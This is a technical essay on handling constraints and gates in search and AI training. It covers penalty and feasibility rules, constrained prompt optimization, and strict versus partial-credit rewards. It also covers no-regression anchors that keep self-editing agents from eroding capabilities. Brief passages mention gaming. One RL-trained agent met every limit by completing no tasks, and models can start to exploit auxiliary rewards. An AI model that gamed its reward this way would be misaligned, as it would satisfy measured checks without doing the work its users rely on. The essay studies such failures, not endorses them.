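Researchers in evolutionary computation use the term "death penalty" for rejecting every candidate that fails any gate. In *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022) object that this method uses no information from failing candidates, takes many evaluations and often fails.

A near miss gets the same verdict as a program that doesn't run, so a search that starts outside the passing set has no signal to show whether it is getting closer. If one candidate in a million passes, the search will need about a million tries to find the first.

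The rule also traps a search that has already found a passing region. Suppose a candidate has 100 on-off settings, and each edit flips each setting with 1% probability. A better passing region differs in three settings, but a candidate with only one or two of them changed fails a gate. The search must flip those three and no others in a single edit, which takes about 2.7 million edits on average. If it could recognize and keep each correct change, it would need about 500 edits.

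Language models can cross some of these gaps because they can make several related changes in one edit. A loop that rejects every failing candidate can also use the failures to choose what to try next. For example, Maesani and colleagues describe a method by Arnold and Hansen that records the direction of each step that breaks a constraint, then takes shorter steps in that direction. The method needs a passing candidate to start from.

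### Ways to rank failing candidates

Most remedies let failing candidates survive for a while, but they rank those candidates in different ways. Suppose a search has found four candidates. A candidate's shortfall is the total number of points by which it misses its thresholds.

| Candidate | Objective | Gates failed | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 80 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 70 | 1 | 8 |
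| Z | 95 | 3 | 30 |

| Rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Outright rejection | W only |
| Penalty of 2.5 per point of shortfall | X (72.5), W (60), Y (50), Z (20) |
| Feasibility rules | W, X, Y, Z |
| Feasibility rules, counting failed gates first | W, Y, X, Z |
| Allowed shortfall of 5 | X, W, Y, Z |
| Shortfall as a second objective | W, X and Z level, then Y |

Penalties work well only if their size is right. Chehouri, Younes and colleagues explain in *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) that too high a penalty keeps the search inside the passing set, so it can't approach the edge from outside, while too low a penalty leaves it outside. Some designers raise the penalty as the search goes on, or adjust it according to how many candidates pass. One method evolves a second population of penalty sizes. These variants mostly replace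 one hard-to-choose number with several.

**Feasibility rules**, which Kalyanmoy Deb proposed in 2000, avoid the problem by never adding the shortfall to the objective. They rank every passing candidate above every failing one, then rank passing candidates by objective and failing ones by total shortfall, smallest first. The designer still has to put the gates on comparable scales before adding up shortfalls. Chehouri and colleagues rank failing candidates by the number of gates they fail and use the shortfall only to break ties, which moves Y ahead of X.

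These rules guide a search outside the passing set, but they don't help it cross a gap. Once a population contains passing candidates, any failing candidate in the gap loses to all of them. Chehouri and colleagues therefore reserve a place in each generation for a promising candidate that only just fails.

**Stochastic ranking** sometimes ranks failing candidates by their objective. The search goes through its list of candidates, comparing neighbors and swapping those that are out of order. If both pass, it compares their objectives. Otherwise it compares objectives with probability *P* and shortfalls with probability 1 − *P*. It repeats this until a full sweep makes no swaps or it reaches a set number of sweeps. As *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) points out, the designer can shift the emphasis from passing the gates to raising the objective by changing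 *P* alone, whatever the objective's units.

With **relaxed thresholds**, the search counts any candidate with a shortfall of at most ε as passing. With ε at zero, this matches Deb's rules, and with ε at infinity the gates have no effect. The search starts with a large ε and reduces it. Relaxing a threshold can join regions that the strict gates separate. In the ring example, moving the ring's inner limit from 2 units to 0.9 connects the left and right pieces, so a population can spread into both before the limit tightens again. According to Maesani and colleagues, a method combining relaxed thresholds with differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones, won the field's main competitions for constrained problems in 2006 and 2010.

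**Treating shortfalls as further objectives** replaces the single ranking with Pareto comparison. X beats Y on both counts, but W, X and Z all survive. This always keeps some failing candidates that might cross a gap, but it also keeps hopeless ones like Z.

**Viability evolution** sets limits on both the gates' scores and the objective, and eliminates any candidate outside them. The limits start loose enough to include the existing candidates, then tighten toward the real thresholds. Maesani and colleagues' first version followed a single line of candidates. It did very well on problems with one peak but poorly when the passing set was in pieces. Their later version runs several local searches, which can settle in different pieces, and divides effort among them according to their progress. On 13 benchmark problems and four engineering designs, it usually reached the optimum with fewer evaluations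 than the methods it was compared with.

A search can also repair failing candidates instead of ranking them. Padhye, Mittal and Deb (2015), in *Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization*, studied ways to move them back into the allowed range. Placing them exactly on the boundary makes the population too uniform, while placing them at random discards whatever was good about them. Their own method usually places a candidate near the boundary if it strayed only a little, and chooses its position more evenly across the range if it strayed far. It worked on problems with up to 500 variables.

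### Which method works best

No constraint-handling method is best on every measure. In *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*, Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues (2018) compared four methods on 14 small problems, most of which had objectives or constraints that changed during the search. They ran each method 30 times with the same differential evolution algorithm. The average errors below are from the five problems used to test one setting for how the constraints moved.

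| Method | Lowest average error | Highest average error |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility rules | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Relaxed thresholds | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Stochastic ranking | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Penalty of 2.5 per unit of shortfall | 0.24 | 2.32 |

The error measure favors methods that quickly find passing candidates and keep them, because Ameca-Alducin and colleagues used the error of the worst candidate in the population whenever the best one failed a constraint. The order changed on other measures. Stochastic ranking was fastest in the runs where it found a near-optimal solution, but the penalty method found one most often. The study used only one penalty size, so a better choice might have lowered the penalty method's error.

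They did not test outright rejection. The reasoning so far suggests that rejection should do well when the search starts with a passing candidate, the set of passing candidates is connected and a fair share of edits pass. Chehouri and colleagues make a similar point about convex problems. If every member of the starting population passes and the search makes new candidates only by blending old ones, all later candidates pass too, so the search needs no rule for handling failures.

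The share of proposals that pass gives a rough idea of how many are wasted if the search rejects every failure outright. If half pass, rejection only doubles the number of proposals needed. At the average pass rates in ConstraintBench, and assuming independent attempts, a loop would need 1.2 attempts per passing answer for choosing sites but 120 for assigning crews. Rejection is reasonable for choosing sites, but for assigning crews the search needs some measure of how close each failure came to passing.

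A designer can have the search rank failing candidates by how far they fall short, or relax the thresholds during the search, and still put a candidate into use only if it passes every gate at the full thresholds.

### Gates without an objective

If a loop has gates but nothing to maximize, every passing candidate is as good as any other, so a loop with one incumbent wanders among them. If each edit is as likely as its reverse, and the incumbent stays in place whenever a proposal fails, the loop spends equal time at every passing candidate it can reach in the long run.

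When candidates have many adjustable properties, a search that wanders through the passing set will spend most of its time only just passing at least one gate, because most of the set lies near its boundary. In a 20-dimensional ball, for example, about 88% of the volume is in the outer tenth of the radius (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

If failing offspring are removed, the population moves toward regions where edits rarely cause failure, even though no gate measures that property. Suppose 90% of offspring pass in one region and 50% in another, and offspring stay in their parents' region. After ten generations, the ratio of the first region's population to the second's has grown about 360-fold.

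Researchers in evolutionary computation have deliberately used gates this way. Novelty search favors candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not they score better. In 2010, Lehman and Stanley added a minimal criterion to it, a gate that a candidate must pass before it can reproduce.

*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) shows a tradeoff between average fitness and novelty in a search for varied house designs. With a minimal criterion as the gate, the population's average fitness reached 0.162 in one version and 0.139 in another. Without one, it was 0.033, but the search found more novel houses. The best house had about the same fitness in every version, between 0.56 and 0.58.

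The stricter criterion was a fitness of 0.2, higher than either average, so many houses must have failed it, presumably because the gate controlled which designs could reproduce but not how their offspring turned out.

Choosing the criterion in advance is difficult because a high one may exclude the whole starting population. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a version whose threshold starts at the lowest possible fitness, so every candidate passes at first. In each generation, the threshold moves part of the way toward a chosen percentile of the population's fitness, and it never falls. This is similar to the relaxed thresholds of constrained optimization, except that the population's progress determines how fast the threshold tightens.

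### Prompt search with thresholds

The same problem arises when a search rewrites the instructions of an AI agent. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, maximize an agent's success at its task while keeping each of several costs below a fixed limit. CAPO stands for Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization. It gives each prompt a combined score,

*J* = task reward − λ₁(cost₁ − limit₁) − … − λₘ(costₘ − limitₘ),

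where each λ is a multiplier that says how much that cost currently matters. All the multipliers start at 1. One round goes as follows.

1. CAPO runs the agent with each prompt in a pool and calculates *J*.
2. It picks several parents at random, favoring those with a high *J*.
3. For each parent, one language model summarizes the failures, grouped by constraint, and another rewrites the prompt. The rewriter sees the multipliers, so it knows which constraints need the most attention.
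4. CAPO tests the new prompts and takes the average costs of the best few in the enlarged pool. If an average is above its limit, that cost's multiplier rises. If it is below, the multiplier falls, though never below zero.
5. The prompts with the highest *J* form the next pool.

CAPO is thus a penalty method that adjusts its own penalties. Unlike a gate, it rewards exceeding a requirement until the multiplier falls to zero.

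Sometimes no multiplier λ gives the best passing prompt the highest combined score. Suppose the limit on a cost is 50. Prompt A has a reward of 62 and a cost of 60, B has 55 and 45, and C has 57 and exactly 50, so C is the best prompt that passes. The combined scores are 62 − 10λ for A, 55 + 5λ for B and 57 for C. A leads when λ is below 0.47 and B leads when it is above. At the crossover both score 57.3, so C never comes first. The published procedure returns the prompt with the highest *J*, which here would be either A, which fails, or B, which passes but has a lower reward than C. A designer could avoid this by choosing the final prompt with strict gates, provided C was still in the pool.

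Dong and colleagues tested CAPO on customer-service agents in three domains, each with two OpenAI models. They limited how often the agent asked for human help, how many unnecessary tool calls it made, and how long the prompt was. They compared CAPO with three other prompt optimizers. APO and GEPA used a score with equal, fixed weights, and MOPO used Pareto ranking.

CAPO met every limit in all six settings. APO, GEPA and the unedited starting prompt each did so in one setting, and MOPO in none. A variant of CAPO that let every prompt in the pool become a parent met them all in three. The next table shows the share of tasks completed, and its last column gives the best result from any of the three other optimizers, all of which broke at least one limit.

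| Domain and model | Starting prompt | CAPO | Best other optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5-mini | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| Airline, GPT-5.1 | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| Retail, GPT-5-mini | 50% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5.1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Telecom, GPT-5-mini | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Telecom, GPT-5.1 | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Average | 48.8% | 55.4% | 59.2% |

Meeting the limits therefore lowered completion by about 4 percentage points on average, but by as much as 20 in one setting. In Dong and colleagues' table, completion for the airline agent with GPT-5.1 fell from 55% with the starting prompt to 45% with CAPO's best passing prompt, although they write that the best passing prompt never did worse. The starting prompt had broken two limits there, so some loss may have been unavoidable. The scores move in steps of 5 or 2.5 points, which suggests only 20 or 40 test tasks per domain,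 so a 10-point difference could come from two tasks.

The count of six against one also makes the other optimizers look worse than they were. In two of the six settings, MOPO's prompt broke only the length limit, once with 5,020 characters against a limit of 5,000. A gate on length would have prevented that without running the agent. The other optimizers also ranked prompts without using the thresholds. The comparison shows that a search should use its thresholds, but it doesn't show that CAPO's multipliers are better than alternatives such as Deb's feasibility rules.

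Dong and colleagues also trained agents directly with reinforcement learning, using fixed penalties for asking for help and for extra tool calls. The stricter penalties were too high for one airline agent, which met every limit but completed no tasks, compared with 15% without training. If every gate only limits things like help requests and tool calls, a candidate can pass easily by doing nothing useful, so the passing set needs either an objective or a gate that requires some success.

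*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses feasibility rules in a prompt search. Its method, GENSEC, chooses from a fixed list of prompts with a limited number of tests. In each round it tests the remaining prompts and ranks those that seem to pass by their main score. It ranks the apparent failures below them by how close they came to passing, then drops the bottom of the list so that further tests go to the highest-ranked prompts.

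Li, Shi and colleagues used this method to choose among up to 100 prompts for summarizing news, with a limit on length. In the two clearest cases, it achieved more than 80% and 90% of the best passing prompt's score, compared with 20% to 50% for spreading the tests evenly. They counted a prompt as passing if it came within 10% of the threshold, so these results don't apply to a strict gate.

In their error bound, the number of tests needed for a given chance of picking the wrong prompt grows with 1/Δ², where a smaller Δ means the closest decision is harder. One limit on Δ is how far the best passing prompt clears the threshold. If that clearance is the smallest gap, halving it requires about four times as many tests. A search that improves its objective by choosing candidates that barely pass a gate therefore makes its final choice harder to verify.

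Most other recent systems don't set thresholds. *MOPrompt* (2025) looks for prompts that are both short and accurate. *MO-CAPO* (2026), which is not a version of CAPO despite its name, balances accuracy against the cost of running the prompt. *MoMHa* (2026) adds safety as a third objective and also optimizes the software around the model. All three use Pareto comparison, which helps when the user hasn't decided how to trade one quality against another. Dong and colleagues point out that every prompt on a Pareto frontier may still break a deployment limit.

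### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

Training a model against gates raises the same choice. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt a task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If 1 attempt in 64 passes and each group has eight attempts, 88% of groups have no success. Partial credit lets the model learn from those groups, but it also rewards failing answers.

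*ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) compares a strict and a loose reward for training shopping agents. The agent had to find a product that matched a customer's requirements for category, attributes, options such as size and color, and price. The loose reward multiplies the category score by the share of all other requirements met. The strict reward multiplies the category score by the share of attributes matched, the share of options matched, and a price score of 1 if the price requirement is met and 0 if not.

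For example, suppose a customer specifies three attributes, two options and a maximum price. A product in the right category that misses one option gets 5/6, or 0.83, from the loose reward and 0.5 from the strict one. A product that matches everything but is too expensive gets 0.83 from the loose reward and 0 from the strict one. The strict reward is therefore a gate for price but gives partial credit for attributes and options. Wang and colleagues rejected a pure pass-or-fail reward because the agent would find it hard to learn in stages.

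They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each reward. For the last column of the table, they first trained the model on 6,000 successful examples from a stronger model, then with the strict reward. Each figure is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement.

| Task | Untrained | Loose reward | Strict reward | Examples, then strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 14.1% | 28.1% | 30.2% | 38.9% |
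| Conversation | 6.5% | 18.6% | 22.3% | 35.5% |
| One request, with customer profile | 17.2% | 33.0% | 38.4% | 57.3% |
| Conversation, with customer profile | 13.6% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 34.4% |

By this measure, the strict reward was better on three of the four kinds of task and tied on the fourth, with an average gain of 2.8 points, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it was better on all four. They suggest that multiplication directs training toward the requirement the agent meets least well, which fits the earlier result that the tightest gate gets the most pressure.

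Starting with examples added 6 to 19 points, more than the choice of reward did. A model that already passes fairly often can learn from a strict reward. Wang and colleagues didn't combine the examples with the loose reward, so it isn't clear whether the examples would have increased or reduced the strict reward's advantage.

Verma recommends a similar order in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs. The steps are to train on examples first, add partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and make the other rewards depend on correctness if the model starts to exploit them. This is the training equivalent of relaxing the thresholds and then tightening them.

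Switching from a lenient reward to a strict one needs care, because a better candidate can end up with a lower score. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research proposals against a checklist of nine pass-or-fail items, five primary and four minor. The reward counts all nine until a proposal meets at least four primary items, then counts only the primary ones, to stop minor items from distracting the model. But under the published formula, a proposal that meets three primary items and all four minor ones scores 7 points, while one that meets all nine scores 5.

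After one round of feedback, the trained model's proposals met an average of 3.2 primary items, just below the point where the reward drops. The reward formula may not be why the average stopped there, since DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without this training, averaged only 3.4. Counting each primary item as 5 points and each minor item as 1 would prioritize primary items without ever lowering the reward when a proposal improves.

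## No-regression gates and the level they compare with

A no-regression gate takes its threshold from the search's history, whereas most of the gates so far had thresholds that a designer chose in advance, such as a score of 60 or a limit of 5,000 characters. It compares a candidate's score on one category of task with the anchor, which is a level that an earlier version reached. The candidate fails if its score is more than a set tolerance below the anchor.

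Designers add these gates because an edit that helps with one kind of task often hurts another. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes this "capability erosion" in agents that revise their own workflows, skills, memory or model weights. One cause is that many kinds of task depend on the same text. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that as tasks change, agents that rewrite a shared prompt or workspace overwrite earlier knowledge (*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, 2026).

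### Three anchors

Hamm and Zhang compare three anchors:

- The incumbent anchor is the current version's score. It moves up or down whenever the loop accepts a candidate.
- The start anchor is the score of the version the search began with. It never moves.
- The record anchor is the best score that any accepted version has reached in that category. It can rise but never fall.

Suppose a category's score started at 0.50, rose to 0.80 and has since slipped to 0.76. With a tolerance of 0.05, the next candidate needs 0.71 under the incumbent anchor, 0.45 under the start anchor and 0.75 under the record anchor.

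The anchor also determines how the passing set changes during the search. Under the start anchor, the category thresholds stay fixed. Under the record anchor, they can only rise, so fewer and fewer versions can meet them. Under the incumbent anchor, they rise or fall with the incumbent's scores.

Most existing regression checks compare a candidate with the incumbent, including, according to Hamm and Zhang, those in SAGE, GRASP, AgentDevel and Self-Harness. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) describes a check closer to a fixed anchor, in which an agent's skills have tests that are written once from their history and reused at every later edit.

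Hamm and Zhang's own rule, TAME, is named after its four settings: tolerance, anchor, margin and evaluation data. Let *s*ᶜ(*h*) be the measured score of version *h* on category *c*, and let *u*(*h*) be the average over all categories. The loop accepts candidate *h*′ in place of incumbent *h* only if

*u*(*h*′) − *u*(*h*) ≥ τ, and

*s*ᶜ(*h*′) ≥ *a*ᶜ − η for every category *c*,

where τ is the margin, *a*ᶜ is the anchor for category *c*, and η is the tolerance. The first inequality always compares the candidate with the incumbent. The choice of anchor affects only the second.

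### How small losses add up

The incumbent anchor limits how much a category can lose in one edit, but not over a run. Suppose there are two categories with exact scores, a tolerance of 0.05 and a margin of 0.01. Each edit lowers category A by 0.05 and raises category B by 0.07, so the average rises by 0.01.

| Accepted edits | Category A | Category B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
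| 1 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

Under the incumbent anchor, all fourteen edits pass, and Category A loses 0.70 in total while the average rises by 0.14. Under the start or record anchor, the first edit passes, but the second fails because it would lower Category A to 0.90, which is below the limit of 1.00 − 0.05. Category A therefore never loses more than 0.05.

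The chain ends when category B's score can't rise enough for another edit. An edit that lowers A by η and raises the average by τ must raise B by η + 2τ, so at most 1/(η + 2τ) edits fit between 0 and 1. A smaller margin τ therefore allows a larger total loss. With η = 0.05, a margin of 0.001 allows nineteen edits and A loses 0.95, while a margin of 0.05 allows six and A loses 0.30.

If scores were exact, setting the tolerance to zero would solve the problem, because no category could fall and the incumbent and record anchors would always be equal. When scores contain error, a category can still fall by up to twice the measurement error at each edit, if the incumbent is measured too low and the candidate too high.

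The start and record anchors differ once a category has improved. In another of Hamm and Zhang's examples, six edits raise category A from 0.50 to 0.80. Each of the next 25 proposals lowers A by 0.019 and raises B by 0.035. The tolerance is 0.02 and the margin is 0.005.

| Anchor | Lowering edits accepted | Final score on A | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 25 | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| Start | 16 | 0.496 | 0.578 |
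| Record | 1 | 0.781 | 0.458 |

Under the start anchor, A loses all of its gain and ends slightly below its starting score. The record anchor preserves A's gain, but the average ends 0.19 lower than under the incumbent anchor. Which result is better depends on whether a high score on B can make up for a low score on A.

Medical researchers call the same accumulation "biocreep". A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a set amount, which makes it a no-regression gate. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an illustration in which four successive treatments, each tested against the one before, are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of care. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about coronary stents and heart valves when each generation is tested only against the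 previous one. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the older drug's original placebo-controlled trials, which is close to using a start anchor.

### What TAME guarantees

TAME's two main theorems concern the average and the separate categories. They hold in every run where no measurement error exceeds its bound, which is ν for a candidate's average gain over the incumbent and ε for the score on any one category. The designer can make such runs as likely as desired by testing on enough items.

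By the first theorem, if the margin τ is larger than ν, every accepted edit raises the true average by at least τ − ν, so the loop can't return to a version it has replaced. A loop can cycle if its acceptance rule doesn't require a single score to rise with each edit. Suppose a loop accepts any version that beats the current one in most categories, and three versions score (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.9). The second beats the first in two of the three categories, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third.

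By the second theorem, no category is ever more than η + 2ε below its starting level under the start anchor, or below its best level so far under the record anchor. These limits hold for any proposer and don't grow with the number of accepted edits.

The 2ε comes from one error in the anchor and one in the candidate's score. For example, suppose the tolerance η is 0.02 and measurements can be off by ε = 0.05. The starting version's true score is 0.80, but it is measured as 0.75. A candidate's true score is 0.68, but it is measured as 0.73. The candidate just passes, and the category has lost 0.12, which is η + 2ε. Later edits can't add to this loss, because the anchor stays at 0.75.

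The guarantees are weak at ordinary sample sizes. With six categories, 300 decisions and 100 test items per category, ε is about 0.24, so the second theorem allows a category to fall by 0.54. The first theorem requires a margin above 0.18, which is more than almost any single edit gains. With 20,000 items per category, the second theorem allows a fall of only 0.08.

These bounds assume new test items at every decision. Hamm and Zhang also prove a version for one reused set, on the condition that the proposer learns only whether each candidate passed. If the loop accepts at most *k* candidates in *T* decisions, the error bound for *K* categories and *n* items per category is

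ε = √[(*k* ln(*T* + 1) + ln(4*KT*/δ)) / 2*n*],

where δ is the chance that some measurement exceeds it. By these formulas, keeping ε at 0.05 with 95% confidence over 300 decisions takes about 2,400 new items per category at each decision, or 710,000 in total. A single reused set needs about 13,800, provided the loop accepts no more than ten candidates.

### Simulated searches

Hamm and Zhang tested the rules on three artificial problems, each with six categories whose scores started between 0.20 and 0.60. In the first, a version is a set of skills chosen from 64, and an edit switches one or two on or off. In the second, it is a point in eight-dimensional space, and an edit is a small random step. In the third, it is a prompt of up to 40 rules, and an edit adds, deletes or swaps a rule. A conflict setting controls how much an edit that helps one category hurts others.

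Each run had 300 decisions and a tolerance of 0.05. A run "lost" a category if the category was ever more than 0.2 below its start. The table gives results at the strongest conflict setting, with 500 runs behind each number. The four rules with a margin used 100 new items per category at each decision and a margin of two standard errors, which is far smaller than the theorem requires. Keep-if-better accepted any rise in the average on a fixed set of 200 items per category.

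| Rule | Runs that lost a category: skills | Steps | Rules | Average gain: skills | Steps | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 98% | 40% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Margin, no anchor | 82% | 27% | 25% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Margin, incumbent anchor | 58% | 20% | 24% | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Margin, start anchor | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Margin, record anchor | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

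On the prompt-rule problem, the incumbent anchor protected categories hardly any better than no anchor. With the incumbent anchor, the share of runs that had lost a category rose from 15%, 8% and 5% on the three problems after 100 decisions to 58%, 20% and 24% after 300. With the start or record anchor, the share never exceeded 1%.

The start-anchor rule gained 0.13 to 0.20 less than keep-if-better, but the anchor accounts for only part of that gap. It gained 0.10, 0.04 and 0.05 less than the rule with the same margin and no anchor. The rest of the gap comes from the margin and the different test data.

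A search can lose a category and later recover it. At medium conflict on the skills problem, 67% of keep-if-better runs lost a category at some point, but only 5% still had a loss at the end. The start anchor also allows a category to fall far below its earlier best while staying above the starting level. In up to 66% of runs with the start anchor, some category fell more than 0.2 below its earlier best, compared with at most 2% with the record anchor.

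Hamm and Zhang also ran the simulations with margins large enough for the theorems to apply. None of the 608,743 accepted edits lowered the true average. At 100 items per category, the loop was so strict that it accepted only one edit in 18,000 runs. At 20,000 items, the start anchor achieved 86% of the gain possible with exact scores at medium conflict and 77% at strong conflict. The largest loss in any category was 0.07 under the start anchor and 0.50 under the incumbent anchor, so certifying the average did not stop losses from accumulating in one category.

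### Prompt editing with a language model

In three further experiments, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, both did the tasks and edited the prompt. One system prompt served six kinds of problem: sums, products, greatest common divisors, least common multiples, counting animals' legs, and finding missing angles. At each decision, the model received the prompt's failures on 12 problems and wrote one revision. Hamm and Zhang then scored every accepted prompt on 500 separate test problems per category.

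The first experiment compared anchors. Each rule had 15 runs of 50 decisions, starting from a generic prompt that averaged 0.39.

| Rule | Average gain | Edits accepted per run | Runs that lost a category at some point | Runs that ended with one lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 0.44 | 9.7 | 7 of 15 | 0 |
| Margin, no anchor | 0.40 | 5.1 | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| Margin, incumbent anchor | 0.34 | 4.1 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
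| Margin, start anchor | 0.37 | 5.2 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Margin, record anchor | 0.34 | 3.6 | 0 of 15 | 0 |

Without an anchor, 13 of 30 runs lost a category, but none of the 30 did under the start and record anchors. The lost category was geometry in 12 of the 13. One edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08. The prompts with a lost category stayed in use for 1 to 21 of the 50 decisions, but the category was back above its starting level by the end of each run.

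These losses matter if the developer releases every accepted prompt, because some users would then get an assistant that could barely do geometry. If the developer releases only the last prompt, keep-if-better did best here, with the highest gain and no lost category.

The experiment shows the value of checking each category but gives little evidence about which anchor to choose. In 7 of the 13 runs, the loss came with the first accepted edit, when the incumbent was still the starting prompt and all three anchors were the same. The runs under the incumbent anchor accepted only about four edits each, too few for small losses to build up. The evidence that small losses build up therefore comes from the proof and the simulations.

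Hamm and Zhang also chose the tasks for their high conflict. In a sample of 100 proposals, 66 raised the average but lowered at least one category by more than 0.05. Such losses would probably be rarer on tasks with less conflict.

The second experiment tested the margin. It started from a strong prompt that averaged 0.78, so few real improvements remained. It used no anchors, and each decision used 50 new items per category.

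| Margin | Average gain | Edits accepted per run | Runs in which the average fell by more than 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 12.0 | 7 of 10 |
| One standard error | 0.034 | 3.9 | 0 of 10 |
| Two standard errors | 0.013 | 1.2 | 0 of 10 |

Without a margin, 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain on the test set. A margin of one standard error prevented the falls and kept almost all of the improvement. A margin of two standard errors lost most of the gain, and two runs accepted no edits.

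The third experiment tested keep-if-better on a small reused set. With 10 items per category, scores on that set overstated the improvement by 0.068 when the editor's feedback came from the same items and by 0.046 when it came from separate ones. With 40 items per category, they overstated it by about 0.01 in both cases.

At each size, 3 of the 20 final prompts had lost a category when the editor saw the set, compared with none when it didn't. The cause isn't certain, because an editor that saw only the small set also had less varied examples to learn from.

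### What a stricter anchor costs

At any single decision, every candidate that passes under the record anchor also passes under the start anchor, and every candidate that passes under the start anchor also passes with no anchor. A stricter anchor can stop the search altogether. On the skills problem at the strongest conflict setting, no candidate passed under the start anchor, even with exact scores. Every skill in that setting hurts each category it doesn't help, so the edits that raised the average took some category too far below its starting score.

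Hamm and Zhang's third theorem bounds the time a search needs when it doesn't stall. Suppose the average has 0.30 left to gain, each accepted edit adds at least 0.01, and each proposal has at least a 5% chance of passing. The search then needs at most 31 acceptances and, ignoring measurement failures, an average of at most 620 decisions. If the chance of passing drops to zero before then, the search stays where it is however long it runs.

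A larger tolerance makes stalling less likely but weakens the protection. At strong conflict, raising the start anchor's tolerance from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the share of runs that lost a category from under 1% to as much as 9%, depending on the problem. At 0.2, the share was as high as 72%.

The incumbent anchor with zero tolerance is a poor way to keep small losses from accumulating. In the simulations, it lost a category in at most 1 of 500 runs, but at medium conflict it gained only 0.08, 0.53 and 0.03 on the three problems. The start anchor with a tolerance of 0.05 gained 0.46, 0.58 and 0.16, and lost a category in about 1% of runs or fewer. Unlike a ban on every small loss, it allows a category to dip and recover.

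Record anchors are also sensitive to noise. A lucky test result can set a record above the true level of the version tested, and every later candidate then has to match that record within the tolerance. Hamm and Zhang reduced this effect in their practical tests by placing the anchors one standard error below the measured scores.

A better proposer can recover some of the lost gain. In one simulation, the proposer made ten rounds of edits before submitting a candidate, choosing among four new drafts and the current one each time. On the prompt-rule problem at strong conflict, the start anchor's gain after 300 decisions rose from 0.05 to 0.29. Each candidate required about 40 edits and 6,000 low-compute evaluations. On the skills problem, the gain rose only from 0.02 to 0.04, so extra search doesn't always overcome the conflict.

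*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in self-evolving agents. Safeguards on candidate selection cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. They made the loop stricter about accepting updates without making its evaluations more accurate. The remaining losses were concentrated in a few runs, so the average over runs could rise while some agents became much worse.

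### Capping the average loss

A designer can instead cap the average loss over all the tasks an agent already does well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Two-Gate rule of this kind. A harness is everything around the language model that the agent can edit, including prompts, code and tools.

The first gate requires enough improvement on tasks the current agent fails. The second caps the average change, in either direction, on tasks it solves at δ. The first gate's threshold must also exceed the largest loss the second gate allows, with room for measurement error. If the agent solves 80% of tasks and δ is 0.05, that loss is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the improvement on failed tasks must add more than 0.04 to the overall score.

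Cai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final agent's overall score exceeds the first agent's by at least the sum of the certified gains over the run. The earlier Statistical Gödel Machine also controls errors in the average over a whole run.

The cap on the average doesn't protect a small group of tasks. If a group makes up a share *w* of the solved tasks, its average change can be as large as δ/*w*. With δ at 0.05, a group that makes up 10% of solved tasks can lose half its score in one update, and a group that makes up 5% can lose all of it. The second gate compares each candidate with the current agent, so later updates can add more losses. TAME's start anchor would limit both the loss in one update and the total over several, if the designer had made the group a category.

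Cai and colleagues also describe a stricter version that caps the average change among the worst-affected share of solved tasks. This protects every group at least that large, even groups nobody has identified, which TAME cannot do. But it needs more test data, and its limit applies only to one update at a time.

The original rule also stops working when the agent's score is close to the maximum. If every task counts as either solved or failed, an agent that solves a share *J* of tasks can gain at most 1 − *J*. The rule subtracts *J*δ, the largest loss the cap δ allows, so it cannot approve any candidate once *J* reaches 1/(1 + δ), even with exact measurements. For a cap of 0.05, that is about 95%. A second rule avoids this limit by subtracting the candidate's measured losses instead.

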